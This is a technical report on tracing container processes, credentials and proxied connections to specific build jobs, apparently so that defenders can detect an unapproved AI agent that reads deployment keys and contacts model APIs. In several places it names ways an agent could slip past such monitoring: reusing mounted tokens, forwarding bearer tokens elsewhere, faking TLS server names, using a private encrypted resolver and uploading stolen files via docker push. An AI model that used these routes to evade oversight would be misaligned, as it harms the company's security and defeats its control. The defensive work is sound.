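A process in a container sometimes affects the host, for instance when an intruder escapes from the container. *CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary audit records can be insufficient to trace such a process, because the same thing can have different names in different namespaces.

In their example, a shell in a container creates a child process whose process ID is 3030 on the host but 10 inside the container. The audit log records the result of the creation call as 10 but refers to process 3030 in later entries, so the lineage breaks in two. The log can also make different objects look the same. It uses the name `/etc/passwd` for both a file in the container and a different file on the host, and two containers can each have a socket on port 4000 that appears identical in the log.

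To address the broken lineage, CLARION gets each process's host process ID from the kernel and works out where each container's files are on the host. It also marks each socket with its network namespace. Winnower added a container label to each record, which does not fix the lineage.

Chen and colleagues tested CLARION on three attacks on Docker. In one, a malicious container overwrote runC, the host program that starts containers. The record of this attack was in disconnected pieces without CLARION, but with it an analyst could see that runC had loaded a library from inside the container. CLARION improved the record of another attack only slightly because that attack involved just one malicious process. They reported an overhead of less than 5%, which seems reasonable for most workers.

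Chen and colleagues define a container as a set of processes that share a process ID (PID) namespace because, they say, container software does not let containers share one. That does not always hold in Kubernetes, which can give all the containers in a pod the same PID namespace or let them use the host's. Control groups are a better way to tell containers apart.

Chen and colleagues found the process-number problem in Sysdig, a monitoring tool closely related to Falco. Falco now has separate fields for the process number on the host and in the container, which is part of the solution. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* (2021) introduced saBPF, which uses eBPF to audit containers individually. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a literature review, reports that saBPF works with Kubernetes and does not need extensive changes to the kernel. The review also describes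 P4CONTROL, which tracks information flow between machines and blocks attacks that spread from one to another.

### Changes after the container starts

A digest covers only the files a container started with, not anything it downloads, compiles or receives later. If an npm package installs `sync.py` during a job on build-07, the image digest does not change. Scanning the image in advance has the same limitation, and *From Hypervisor to Container* notes that such scans cannot find backdoors that appear only at runtime.

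A container usually stores new and modified files in a writable upper layer, separate from the image's read-only lower layers. Falco can report which of these a running program's file came from, so it can show that a program was not in the image.

This is a strong warning on a dataset worker, which should rarely need new programs. On a build worker, newly compiled programs would trigger it constantly. It would also miss `sync.py`, because that script runs in the Python that came with the image. Falco has a similar field for files that a process opens, which could show that Python had read a script from the upper layer.

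Mounted volumes need separate treatment because their files belong to neither the upper nor the lower layer. Companies often mount the project's folder from the host, and an agent in that folder would not look like an addition to the container. Falco can list each mount with its source, its destination and whether the container may write to it.

| Change after start | Record to add | What the record can miss |
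|---|---|---|
| New or modified program | Whether the program's file is in the upper layer | Scripts that run in an interpreter from the image |
| New script | The file's path, hash and layer | Code on the command line or from a pipe |
| Program on a mounted volume | List of mounts, and the time when the file last changed | Which other machine or job wrote the file |
| Program that exists only in memory | Falco's field for programs that run from memory | Code that an intruder loads into an existing process |
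| Package installed during the job | Package names, versions and hashes | Files that the package's own script downloads |

In *Malware Detection in Docker Containers*, Nousias, Katsaros and colleagues (2025) propose converting a container's entire file system into a large picture and training an image-recognition model to identify compromised containers. They published a dataset of 3,364 benign and compromised examples for this task. The method could detect malicious files that arrived after the container started, but it needs a copy of the file system, which an ephemeral worker may delete within minutes. It also cannot find a program that was never saved to a file.

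For most build workers, package records are probably the most useful addition. They could show that a job on build-07 installed a new version of a package nine seconds before it first connected to a model API, even though the image had not changed for weeks. The company could then search for other jobs that installed the same version, including those that used a different image.

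## Service identities and the credentials a connection uses

Suppose `sync.py`, the script from the npm package, is an agent. At 02:14:31, 24 seconds after contacting the model API, it reads a deployment key from the company's Kubernetes cluster. The sensor on build-07 records the process, its lineage and its image. The cluster's API server, which programs use to read and change the cluster, keeps a separate audit log that identifies callers by the credentials they present. To connect the two records, the analyst needs to know which credentials the job had and which one the process used.

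### Account, assigned identity and credential

A question about the identity behind a connection can have three different answers.

| Question | Answer on build-07 | Where the analyst finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which account does the process run under? | The Linux user `builder` | The sensor |
| Which identity did the company assign to the workload? | The Kubernetes service account `node-tests` | The pod's settings |
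| Which credential did the connection present? | Usually a token for `node-tests`, but possibly a cloud key or a developer's personal token | The receiving service's audit log |

Every job on build-07 runs as `builder`, so the Linux user is the least informative identifier. The credential is the hardest to find because it travels inside the encrypted connection, where most sensors cannot read it.

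A connection's credential normally belongs to the assigned identity, so a mismatch needs an explanation. In *Runtime Identity Attribution with eBPF, IAM, and CloudTrail*, akashmandal001 describes an analytics pod that uses the checkout service's cloud role because of a configuration mistake. A mismatch can also occur in pods that share their host's network, because AWS notes that they can always reach the metadata service, which supplies the virtual machine's own cloud credentials. AWS's standard tools use the pod's credentials if the company has set them up for that pod. If a request from such a pod carries the machine's credentials instead, a program probably asked the metadata service for them directly.

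Suppose that, among the runs in the earlier example that contact a model API, a mismatch appeared in 10% of those with an unapproved agent and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio would be 100, so a mismatch would raise the probability of an unapproved agent from 0.2% to about 17%.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://example.org/builds/node-tests`. SPIRE is software that checks workloads and issues credentials containing these names. It has a central server and a local service on each worker. (SPIRE calls the local service an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) Based on SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a process on build-07 would get its identity as follows:

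1. The company registers the SPIFFE ID together with the properties a workload must have to receive it, such as the service account `node-tests`.
2. When the local service starts, it proves to the server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it can send an identity document that the server checks with Amazon.
3. The server sends the local service the registered entries for that machine and signs a certificate for each. The local service keeps the certificates in a cache.
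4. A process connects to the local service through a socket on the machine and asks for an identity.
5. The local service gets the caller's process number from the kernel, so the process cannot simply claim to be another one. It then looks up the process's properties in the kernel and in Kubernetes.
6. If the properties match an entry, the local service returns that entry's certificate.

Checking a process before issuing a credential is called workload attestation. According to Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, SPIRE can check properties including the container's image digest, the service account, the user ID and a program hash. SPIRE therefore does much of what a sensor does to attribute connections.

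Most of this information does not reach the receiving service, which gets a certificate with the SPIFFE ID but no process number. The company should therefore keep the local service's request log. Two jobs on build-07 that match the same entry would get the same cached certificate, so the receiving service could not distinguish them even by logging the certificate's hash.

Encryption Consulting advises giving each entry enough properties to identify its workload uniquely, because a workload may otherwise be able to claim other identities registered for its machine. This would not stop `sync.py` from claiming the tests' identity, because it has the same service account, image and Python program as the tests.

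### Kubernetes tokens

By default, Kubernetes puts a token file in every container. The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text containing named values called claims. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the claims include the service account, the pod's name and unique identifier (UID), the worker's name, an expiry time and the token's own identifier (`jti`). The token is "bound" to the pod, so the API server stops accepting it once the pod no longer exists.

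Tokens last an hour by default, and Kubernetes replaces them before they expire. A three-hour job would therefore use several tokens with different identifiers but keep the same pod UID.

The Kubernetes API server can log a token's identifier when it issues the token and with every request that uses it. *KEP-4193*, the feature's design document, gives the example of an administrator who notices strange requests from an unknown service account. The administrator takes the token identifier from one of the requests, finds the log entry recording when the API server issued that token, and sees who asked for it. The feature has been generally available since Kubernetes 1.32.

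Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* describes the same search for Google's managed Kubernetes service. When the credential is a certificate, the log contains its hash instead of a token identifier. The documentation spells the field's prefix two ways, `authentication.k8s.io` and `authentication.kubernetes.io`, so an analyst should search for both.

The token identifies a pod rather than a process, because any container that mounts the token's volume can read it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, services outside the cluster that check only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it after its pod is gone. A token stolen in the last minute of a short job could then work for most of another hour. A service can prevent this by having the API server review each token.

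Administrators cannot revoke an issued token directly. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes TokenRequest API*, they have to delete the object it is bound to, such as the pod. Kubernetes still lets people create tokens that never expire. These are not bound to a pod, so the audit log cannot show which pod used them.

### Tokens for build jobs

GitHub can issue a signed token to a job, which the job presents to a cloud provider or an internal service. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the token's claims, which include the repository, the workflow file's exact version, the run number, the attempt number and the account that started the run. These claims were not enough to identify the exact job until November 2025, when GitHub added `check_run_id`, which differs between jobs in the same run (GitHub, 2025). Unlike `GITHUB_JOB`, it also distinguishes the copies of a repeated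 job.

GitHub's token includes the type of runner but not the specific runner, so the analyst also needs the runner's own logs to trace the job to build-07. A sample token in GitLab's *Add runner_id, runner_environment and sha claims to CI JWT V2* contains both a job number and a runner number.

A token's claims help an investigation only if the receiving service stores them. Cloud providers typically decide whether to accept a token by checking its subject, such as `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`. This subject names a repository and a branch, so every ordinary job on that branch has the same one. If the service logs only the subject, investigators cannot tell from its logs which of those jobs connected.

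The same subject could refer to different owners at different times if somebody registered an organisation name that its previous owner had given up. For repositories created on GitHub's main service after 15 July 2026, the subject includes permanent owner and repository numbers, which prevents this. Older repositories generally keep the previous format unless their owners change the format, or rename or transfer the repository.

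Jobs also use tokens to access GitHub itself. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, the audit log records a SHA-256 hash of the token used, for several kinds of token. A sensor that replaces tokens in command lines with keyed hashes could not match them to this log, because the key changes the hash, so it would also have to store the ordinary SHA-256 hash. That should be safe for long random tokens, but not for guessable passwords.

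### Temporary cloud roles

A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program can use for a limited time. A job or pod exchanges its token for temporary credentials, then uses those credentials for its requests. In AWS, the audit log, CloudTrail, has one entry for the exchange and one for each logged request.

The access key ID, the non-secret part of the temporary credentials, links a request to the exchange that issued its credentials. Mitiga's *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024) shows how to take the ID from a suspicious request and search for the exchange that returned it. The details in the exchange's log entry depend on how the pod got its credentials. With AWS's older method, IAM Roles for Service Accounts, Mitiga found the service account, its namespace and the cluster's identity provider. With the newer EKS Pod Identity, the entry also names the pod and cluster. AWS lists the pod's UID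 among the tags it adds.

This method has gaps too. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* states that the access key ID may be missing or empty for security reasons. The pod's details can also be lost, because AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* requires a company to turn the tags off if it adds a policy to narrow a pod's permissions. To limit permissions and keep the tags, a company could create a narrower role for each type of job.

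When a build job uses its GitHub token to assume an AWS role, it chooses a session name, which AWS includes in the log entries for later requests. Using the workflow's run number as the name makes ordinary jobs easy to tell apart, but code that an intruder runs in the job could request a new session under another name. An administrator can make AWS require a source identity, which stays in the log when a job uses one role to assume another.

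| Credential | Identifiers available from the receiving side's logs | Narrowest reliable match |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE certificate | SPIFFE ID, and the certificate's hash if the service logs it | Registered entry on one worker |
| Kubernetes token at the API server | Service account, pod name and UID, worker, token identifier | Pod |
| GitHub job token at an internal service | Run, attempt and job numbers, if the service stores them | Job |
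| AWS role through IAM Roles for Service Accounts | Access key ID; service account and namespace from the exchange | Temporary session |
| AWS role through EKS Pod Identity | Access key ID; pod name, pod UID and cluster from the exchange | Pod |
| Fixed key | The key's identifier | Everyone who has a copy |

### Joining the worker's record to the audit log

When `sync.py` reads the deployment key, the sensor on build-07 and the API server record the following.

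| Field | Connection record on build-07 | API server's audit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Open from 02:14:31.2 to 02:14:33.9 | 02:14:31.6 |
| Pod | `job-8841`, UID `6c1f…` | `job-8841`, UID `6c1f…` |
| Process | 48213, `python3 sync.py` | Not recorded |
| Token identifier | Not recorded | `c41d…` |
| Service account | `node-tests`, from the pod's settings | `node-tests` |
| Request | Not recorded | Read the secret `deploy-key` |

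Starting from the audit entry, the analyst can join them in four steps:

1. Search the audit log for the entry in which the API server issued token `c41d…`. It should show that the Kubernetes service on build-07 requested the token for `job-8841`. If another account requested it, somebody created an extra token for the same service account.
2. Use the pod's UID to find all the connections from that pod. The name alone is not enough, because a later pod can have the same name.
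3. Keep the connections to the API server that were open at 02:14:31.6, with an allowance for differences between the two clocks. It would be a mistake to keep only those that opened at that time, since one connection can carry many requests.
4. Read the process and its lineage from the remaining record.

If two processes in the pod had open connections to the API server, the analyst could identify the job but not the process. Records of which process opened the token file may identify the process.

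When an audit entry has no matching connection, the token may have been used on another machine, or the sensor may have missed the connection. A connection without an audit entry can mean that the receiving service does not log that kind of request. akashmandal001 recommends treating both kinds of mismatch as signals, but also points out that CloudTrail entries arrive late and that some joins will fail. A rule that raises an alert for every unmatched record should therefore wait until the slower log has arrived.

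### When 200 jobs share a credential

Suppose that 200 jobs run at the same time and all use one fixed key for an internal package service. The service's log records the key's identifier and the time of each request, but no pod or token identifier. All the workers also reach the service from the same address, so the analyst can match requests to jobs only by time. An incident in July 2026 also involved a shared package-service credential.

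The expected number of connections from other jobs that also match a request is

(N − 1) × r × (d + 2w)

where N is the number of jobs that share the key, r is how often each job connects to the service, d is how long a connection lasts and w is the allowance for clock differences in each direction. If each job connects once every 300 seconds for 3 seconds, and the analyst allows 2 seconds, the result is 199 × (1/300) × 7, or about 4.6. Only one job would match about 1% of requests, assuming that the jobs connect at random times. An analyst who chose one of the matching connections at random would be right about 21% of the time.

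| Jobs that share the credential | Clock allowance | Matching connections from other jobs | Requests that match only one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 seconds | 4.6 | 1% |
| 200 | None | 2.0 | 14% |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 81% |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0 | 100% |

Synchronizing the clocks better would help little, because 86% of requests would still match more than one job even if the clocks agreed perfectly. The results would be worse if many jobs started together, as nightly builds often do.

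When each job has its own credential, the company can use the credential's identifier to find the job it was issued to, and needs the time only to find the process within that job. The company can also withdraw one job's credential without stopping the other 199 jobs.

### The cost of separate credentials

Issuing an identity for every job can add a lot of overhead. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes a product that runs workloads in isolated zones, each with its own local SPIRE service, and acknowledges that this requires many more of these services than the usual one per machine. Workloads also come to depend on SPIRE. Encryption Consulting warns that if it fails to issue identities, authentication fails in all the workloads that need them. For databases, akashmandal001 suggests measuring how many workloads share a user before deciding whether separate credentials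 are worthwhile.

These are reasonable objections to giving each job its own registered identity and permissions, but a job can have its own credential without either. All 200 jobs could share the service account `node-tests` and its permissions, while each pod receives a different token. Kubernetes does this by default when each job runs in its own pod, and GitHub can issue a separate token to each job.

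The number of tokens is also manageable. The example company runs about 20,000 jobs a day, so it would issue a job token about every four seconds on average. The harder part is probably changing older services that accept only fixed keys, and storing the token identifiers in their logs. It makes sense to start with services that hold secrets or can deploy software. For the rest, one key per project may be a good compromise. If no more than ten jobs shared each key, about four in five requests in the example would match only one job.

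### Why a valid credential does not clear a connection

The identity in the audit entry for `sync.py` looks normal because the token is genuine, it belongs to the right pod, and the service account has permission to read the secret. The script read the token file that Kubernetes had put in its container. Code running in a workload can usually do the same, whether it came from a malicious package, an intruder or an approved agent that has misunderstood its task.

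A matching credential is therefore only weak evidence against an agent. With the earlier figures, 99.9% of legitimate runs and 90% of agent runs show no mismatch. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, so a match lowers the probability of an agent only from 0.2% to 0.18%.

An intruder may also be able to get credentials from other jobs on the same worker. AWS cautions that containers are not a security boundary, even with Pod Identity, because pods on one machine share a kernel.

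Kubernetes and GitHub tokens are also bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If `sync.py` sent its token to another machine that could reach the API server, the audit log would record that machine's requests under `job-8841` and build-07. The worker's name comes from the token, so the name does not show where the request was made.

Kubernetes suggests that services able to verify the calling machine separately should compare it with the worker named in the token and reject the request if they differ. This would stop the other machine from using the token, but not another process on build-07. The API server does not check the worker's name in pod tokens, so for requests to it, the company has to rely on the join with connection records or on the source address.

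A SPIRE certificate is harder to misuse because the caller must also have the matching private key. But a process that uses the certificate normally also receives the key, so an intruder who controls the process may be able to copy both. A short certificate lifetime limits the damage, but any copies can still be used until the certificate expires.

### Proposed standards for agent identities

An approved coding agent often uses the same credentials as the rest of its job, so the audit log cannot show whether the agent or an ordinary test made a request. Standards organisations have begun work on this problem, but as of early October 2026 none of the proposals described here was a finished standard.

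The most detailed work is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?* explains that the proposal treats an agent as a kind of workload and recommends SPIFFE or similar identifiers, together with OAuth 2.0, a common framework for granting limited access. SecureW2 also stresses that the proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. The version of 1 June 2026 expires on 3 December.

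In its July 2026 notes, the IETF's workload identity working group (WIMSE) announced a separate meeting on agent authentication. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) argues for giving agents independent identities and managing their credentials separately. That draft is an individual proposal, and its February version expired on 1 September.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*, the paper outlines a possible project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents, and NIST accepted comments until 2 April. *Advancing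 Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo is scheduled to speak about the next steps on 10 November.

A company can give an approved agent its own identity without waiting for these standards, by running it in a separate pod with its own service account. The agent's requests then appear in the audit log under a different name from the build's. A separate container in the same pod would not be enough, because Kubernetes assigns the service account to the whole pod.

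If every approved agent had its own service account, a process that behaved like an agent while using an ordinary build token would be easier to recognise as unapproved. This would not make an unapproved agent identify itself. `sync.py`, for example, would still use whatever token it found.

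## Connections through address translation, proxies and shared services

The analyst could match `sync.py` to the API server's log because the script opened its own connection to the server. On many networks, jobs reach other services through an intermediary, a process or service that opens a connection for another process. If `sync.py` used a proxy, the proxy would own the outside connection, and the proxy's lineage would lead to whatever started it. The sensor would correctly identify the proxy as the connection's owner, but the analyst still would not know which job had requested the connection.

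A connection seen at the firewall or internet gateway can be traced only to the intermediary, unless the intermediary records where each request came from. Suppose two jobs each send a request to a proxy at about the same time, and the proxy connects to a model API for one and to a package registry for the other. If the jobs had swapped requests, the firewall would have recorded the same two connections. Timing and data volumes may make one job the more likely source of a connection, but on a busy proxy several jobs will often fit.

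In Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short programs called functions, several functions can share one network interface, so the interface's address does not identify the function. AWS (2021) added the interface's identifier to the audit log of function calls, so customers can check which functions used it. If two functions used the interface at the same time, the identifier alone would not separate their connections.

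| Intermediary | Owner of the outside connection | Record that leads back to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Address translation | The job's process, but under another address or port | Translation table of the kernel or gateway |
| Sidecar or outbound proxy | The proxy | Proxy log with an authenticated caller and the ports on both sides |
| Shared name resolver | The resolver | Name lookup recorded at the asking process |
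| Container daemon | The daemon | Daemon's log, and the caller on its local socket |
| Package cache | The cache, or nobody if it already has a copy | Cache's request log with the caller and the package hash |

### Address translation and Kubernetes service addresses

Network address translation (NAT) changes the addresses or ports in packets in transit. Suppose a pod on build-07 has the private address 10.42.7.23. When a process in the pod contacts a machine outside the cluster, the kernel typically replaces the pod's address with the worker's own, 10.20.4.17. It may also change the source port to avoid a conflict with another connection. The kernel stores the original and translated addresses and ports in its connection-tracking table, conntrack, so it can reverse the change in the replies.

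The table entry links the sensor's record of the connection to the firewall's, but the sensor has to copy the entry before the kernel deletes it, which happens after the connection ends. The *JSON flows format reference* for OKD, an open-source Kubernetes distribution, lists suitable fields: the translated source and destination addresses, both translated ports and a zone number. Zones let the kernel distinguish connections when two networks use the same private addresses.

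Kubernetes also translates destinations. A service address is a stable virtual address for a group of pods that do the same work, and the cluster's network software sends each connection to one of them. In the discussion thread *How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs*, a developer of the monitoring tool Coroot explains that the address a process asks for is often not the final destination. Coroot reads conntrack to find the actual destination, then matches it to the sockets on which containers are listening.

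Which table to read depends on the network software. Kube-proxy, Kubernetes' usual component for address translation, works through chains of kernel firewall rules, while Cilium can bypass those rules and use eBPF, according to slides from Cisco (2026). Calico's eBPF mode keeps its own connection table and changes the source port if two connections would otherwise look the same, according to Tigera's *Calico eBPF Source IP Preservation*. Some systems keep no connection table. daily.dev's *The invisible engineering behind Lambda's network* reports that Lambda's engineers replaced the kernel's translation with eBPF programs that rewrite packets without storing each connection. In such a system, the record to keep is the rewriting rule and when it was in force.

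Copying the table can also fail under load. Datadog's sensor originally listened for conntrack updates. On hosts with many new connections, this used so much processing power that Datadog limited the number of updates. According to the eBPF Foundation's case study, the sensor then lost data and had no translated address for some connections. Build workers open many short connections, so a company should count missing translations on these machines in particular.

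Cloud providers' logs can show part of a connection's path. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026) announced fields for the next network interface on that path, which help analysts follow traffic through NAT gateways and load balancers. The logs can also include a company's tags for its virtual machines. An analyst could use these fields to trace a connection to build-07, but would not be able to tell which of its jobs made the connection.

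### How much accuracy translation costs

In *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems*, Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025) measured how address translation affected four monitoring tools. They ran three test applications with 12 to 29 services on three virtual machines. In one set-up, the services communicated without translation. In another, each machine translated addresses for its own containers. In the last, the services used public addresses, so an AWS gateway outside the machines also translated their traffic.

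The researchers compared the links each tool found with the applications' known designs. Recall is the share of real links that a tool found.

| Tool | How it links the two ends | Recall without translation | Recall with translation on the machines | Recall with an outside gateway as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caretta | Addresses and ports | 0.79–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepFlow | TCP sequence numbers and timing | 0.52–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
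| Coroot | Addresses, ports and conntrack | 0.79–1.00 | 0.75–0.88 | 0–0.19 |
| The researchers' tool | An identifier added to a packet | 0.71–1.00 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.71–1.00 |

Coroot did well when it could read the address translation table on the machine doing the translation. When the outside gateway translated the addresses, Coroot found no links in one application, and only 24% and 46% of the links it reported in the other two were correct. The incorrect links are probably worse for an investigation than the missing ones, because an analyst might act on them.

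The researchers' tool adds a 16-byte identifier to the TCP header of one packet per connection, and a sensor on the receiving machine reads it. Address translation does not change the identifier. The tool missed some links in one application because it started from a single process and could not reach services that had no connection to that process. The method works well for traffic inside a company, but not for connections to a model API, because the company has no sensor on the provider's servers.

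The identifier also does not pass through a proxy, which ends one TCP connection and opens another. The tool therefore shows the proxy as a separate process. In one test, it showed that Docker's proxy was forwarding data between containers on the same machine. Coroot showed those containers as directly connected, and Landau and colleagues counted both results as correct. That is reasonable for a map of services, but an analyst looking for the owner of a particular socket would need to know about the proxy.

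### Sidecars and outbound proxies

A sidecar is a proxy that runs next to a program, usually in the same pod. Companies use sidecars to encrypt traffic and control which services may communicate. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (Brandner, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sidecar processes all traffic between pods, and that this traffic typically passes through the loopback interface, which carries a machine's connections to itself. A sensor then records one local connection from Python to the sidecar and another from the sidecar to the destination. An analyst who searches by destination therefore finds the correct pod, but finds the sidecar's process instead of the Python process.

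The sidecar's log can link the two connections if it includes the addresses and ports of both. A company may lose this link if it speeds up its network by letting some requests skip the sidecar, because those requests would not appear in the log. For example, Brandner and colleagues' system, Beeline, enforces most policies in the kernel and uses the sidecar only for the rest. A company using such a system would need the same fields from the kernel program.

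An outbound proxy controls internet access for many workers. For encrypted traffic, a program usually sends the proxy a CONNECT request with the destination's name and port, and the proxy looks up the name and opens a tunnel. A detection rule that matches DNS queries from suspicious processes, like Elastic's rule for common model endpoints, would not trigger because the query comes from the proxy.

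The proxy's log should identify the caller by a credential the proxy has checked, ideally a separate one for each job, since many jobs can share the worker's address. AWS describes an alternative for Lambda, in which a logging proxy runs inside each function's execution environment. A build system could similarly run one small proxy per job, so that each connection can be matched to a job by the proxy that handled it.

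Some proxies decrypt requests and send those from several jobs over one outgoing connection. These requests can't be told apart by port, so the proxy has to give each request an identifier, log that identifier with the caller, and pass it on to the next service. The proxy should generate the identifier itself, because if it accepted one from the job, an intruder could copy an identifier from another job's request.

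Distributed tracing uses such identifiers to follow a request through many services. Netflix uses it to map its services, but traces only a sample of requests and may miss rarely used paths (Jain, Sukumar and colleagues, 2026, *From Silos to Service Topology*). If a company traced 1% of requests, an agent's single upload would have a 99% chance of not being traced. Logging the identifier of every request that leaves the company's network is safer, even if the logs omit the detailed timings that make full tracing expensive.

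If a proxy has no useful log, a sensor could try to track the data through the machine. Poeng and Schumacher propose a system that uses eBPF and information-flow tracking to associate network traffic within a container host. They designed it to find intruders moving between cloud environments.

### Resolvers, container daemons and package caches

When Python on build-07 looks up a model provider's name, it usually queries a resolver shared by the whole cluster, and the resolver queries outside servers. Only the resolver's query reaches the company's firewall. If the resolver already has the answer in its cache, it sends no outside query.

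The resolver's log may contain the pod's address, but a sensor can also record the lookup when the process sends it. Red Hat's *Network Observability* describes using eBPF to track DNS and add domain names to connection records. On some Linux systems, programs can send lookups to a resolver on the same machine through a local socket instead of the network. A sensor that watches only DNS packets would attribute these lookups to the resolver.

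Container daemons also hide the caller. If a job runs `docker pull`, the Docker client sends the request to the Docker daemon through a local socket, and the daemon contacts the registry. The daemon's log has the image name and the time. To find the job, the sensor should record which process connected to the local socket, using information available from the kernel. An agent could also use `docker push` to upload stolen files inside an image, and the sensor would show only the daemon contacting a registry.

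In Kubernetes, the runtime usually downloads an image before the job's container starts, so the job has no process yet to own the connection. The pod's events contain the image name and the time of the download. Kubernetes normally deletes events after an hour, so the company has to copy them elsewhere to keep them longer.

A package cache also separates the outside connection from the installation in time. If a job requests a new npm package at 01:00, the cache downloads and stores it. When a job on build-07 installs the same package at 02:13, the cache sends its stored copy and makes no outside connection. The firewall log may show one download for hundreds of installations. If the package turns out to be malicious, the company needs the cache's request log to find every job that received it. The log should include the package's hash because two registries can offer different files under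 the same name and version. The July 2026 intrusion also involved a package proxy.

### One connection across three hops

Suppose the company sends all outside traffic from build-07 through a proxy at 10.20.8.5. A model provider reports a suspicious connection at 03:20:16 from the company's public address, 198.51.100.7, and source port 61007. The connection passed from build-07 to the proxy, from the proxy to the internet gateway, and from the gateway to the provider. The company has these records:

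| Record | Incoming side | Outgoing side | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's translation log | 10.20.8.5:40122 → 203.0.113.40:443 | 198.51.100.7:61007 → 203.0.113.40:443 | Start and end times |
| Proxy log | 10.20.4.17:52107 → 10.20.8.5:3128 | 10.20.8.5:40122 → 203.0.113.40:443 | Caller `job-9017`, requested name, start and end times |
| Translation table on build-07 | 10.42.7.23:38610 → 10.20.8.5:3128 | 10.20.4.17:52107 → 10.20.8.5:3128 | Time of the copy |
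| Sensor on build-07 | None | 10.42.7.23:38610 → 10.20.8.5:3128 | Process 51310, `python3 sync.py`, pod `job-9017` |

The analyst works backwards from the provider's report:

1. In the gateway's log, find the entry with public port 61007 that was open at 03:20:16. Its incoming side gives the proxy's address and port 40122.
2. In the proxy log, find the entry whose outgoing side has port 40122. Its incoming side leads to build-07 and port 52107.
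3. In the stored translations from build-07, find port 52107 on the outgoing side. The incoming side is the pod's address and port 38610.
4. In the sensor's records, find the process that used this address and port.

At each step, the incoming side of one record matches the outgoing side of the next. The times of the two records must also overlap, because machines reuse ports. The caller in the proxy log is a useful check, because if it had been another job, `sync.py` might have used that job's credential.

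The proxy log is the most likely weak point. Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, omits the client's port and its own outgoing port from its default log format, although administrators can add both. Without port 40122, the analyst would have to match the gateway's entry to the proxy's by destination and time. If 40 jobs had tunnels to the same provider at 03:20:16, all 40 would match the gateway's entry.

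### How a destination gets its name

The proxy log in the example contains the name the program asked for. This is strong evidence of where the connection went, because the proxy looked up the name itself. Without a proxy, the company has to take the name from the DNS lookup or the start of the encrypted connection.

After a process looks up a name in DNS, the sensor can attach that name to the process's next connection to the returned address. The sensor should save the name with the connection record immediately, since Canale and Soulis lost their matches when the computer's DNS cache expired. The method fails if the process already has the address or uses an encrypted lookup that the sensor cannot read. The match is also ambiguous if a process looks up two names that share an address.

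Most encrypted connections use TLS, and the client's first TLS message normally contains the server's name in readable form. The name distinguishes services that share an address, but the client chooses it. An agent could put a harmless name in this message and then request another site at the same address over the encrypted connection, if the provider permits it. This can also mislead a proxy that tunnels connections without decrypting them.

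With Encrypted Client Hello, the readable part of the message contains only a name that many sites share, so the firewall can identify the hosting provider but not the service. Programs usually get the encryption keys through DNS, so a company that controls its workers' resolver can withhold them. This does not stop a program that uses its own encrypted resolver.

| Source of the name | Many services on one address | Encrypted server name |
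|---|---|---|
| Address alone | Fails | No effect |
| DNS lookup by the same process | Works unless the process looked up several of the names | Works if the sensor can read the lookup |
| TLS handshake seen by the firewall | Works if the client gives the true name | Gives only the shared name |
| CONNECT request to a proxy | Works unless the client requests another site inside the tunnel | Works |

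A sensor on the worker can also read data before encryption. TechTarget's *Zero-code Kubernetes observability with eBPF demo* explains that an HTTPS request is already encrypted when it reaches the socket, so OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool reads it in the program's TLS library. A sensor that hooks only one library misses programs that contain their own encryption code.

Published address ranges identify a connection's destination less precisely than a name does. Each entry in Netdata's *AWS IP Ranges* lists a block of addresses, a region and an AWS service. These entries could show that a job contacted Amazon's storage service, but not whose storage it used.

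### Netflix's attribution of flow logs

Netflix's experience shows how often a company can name the wrong owner when it looks up an address after the connection. Xie, Shultz and Xu described the problem on Netflix's engineering blog in April 2025, and sysdesign-wiki's *How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs* (2025) quotes their post at length. Sensors on Netflix's machines produce about 5 million TCP connection records a second. A central service, FlowCollector, adds to each record the workload at each end of the connection.

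FlowCollector originally relied on Sonar, an internal service that reported when an address got a new owner. If an address moved from workload X to workload Y and Sonar's report was late, FlowCollector attributed Y's connections to X. If addresses change owners every 10 minutes and each report is 30 seconds late, about 5% of connections are attributed to the wrong owner, assuming connections are evenly spread over time. In the earlier example, a 5% error rate reduced the probability of an unapproved agent from 15% to 3%.

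Netflix tried having FlowCollector hold the records for 15 minutes before attributing them, to give late reports time to arrive. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, and it made the data less current. Waiting cannot help if a report arrives after the 15 minutes or never arrives. Sonar's timestamps could also be inaccurate, which waiting cannot correct.

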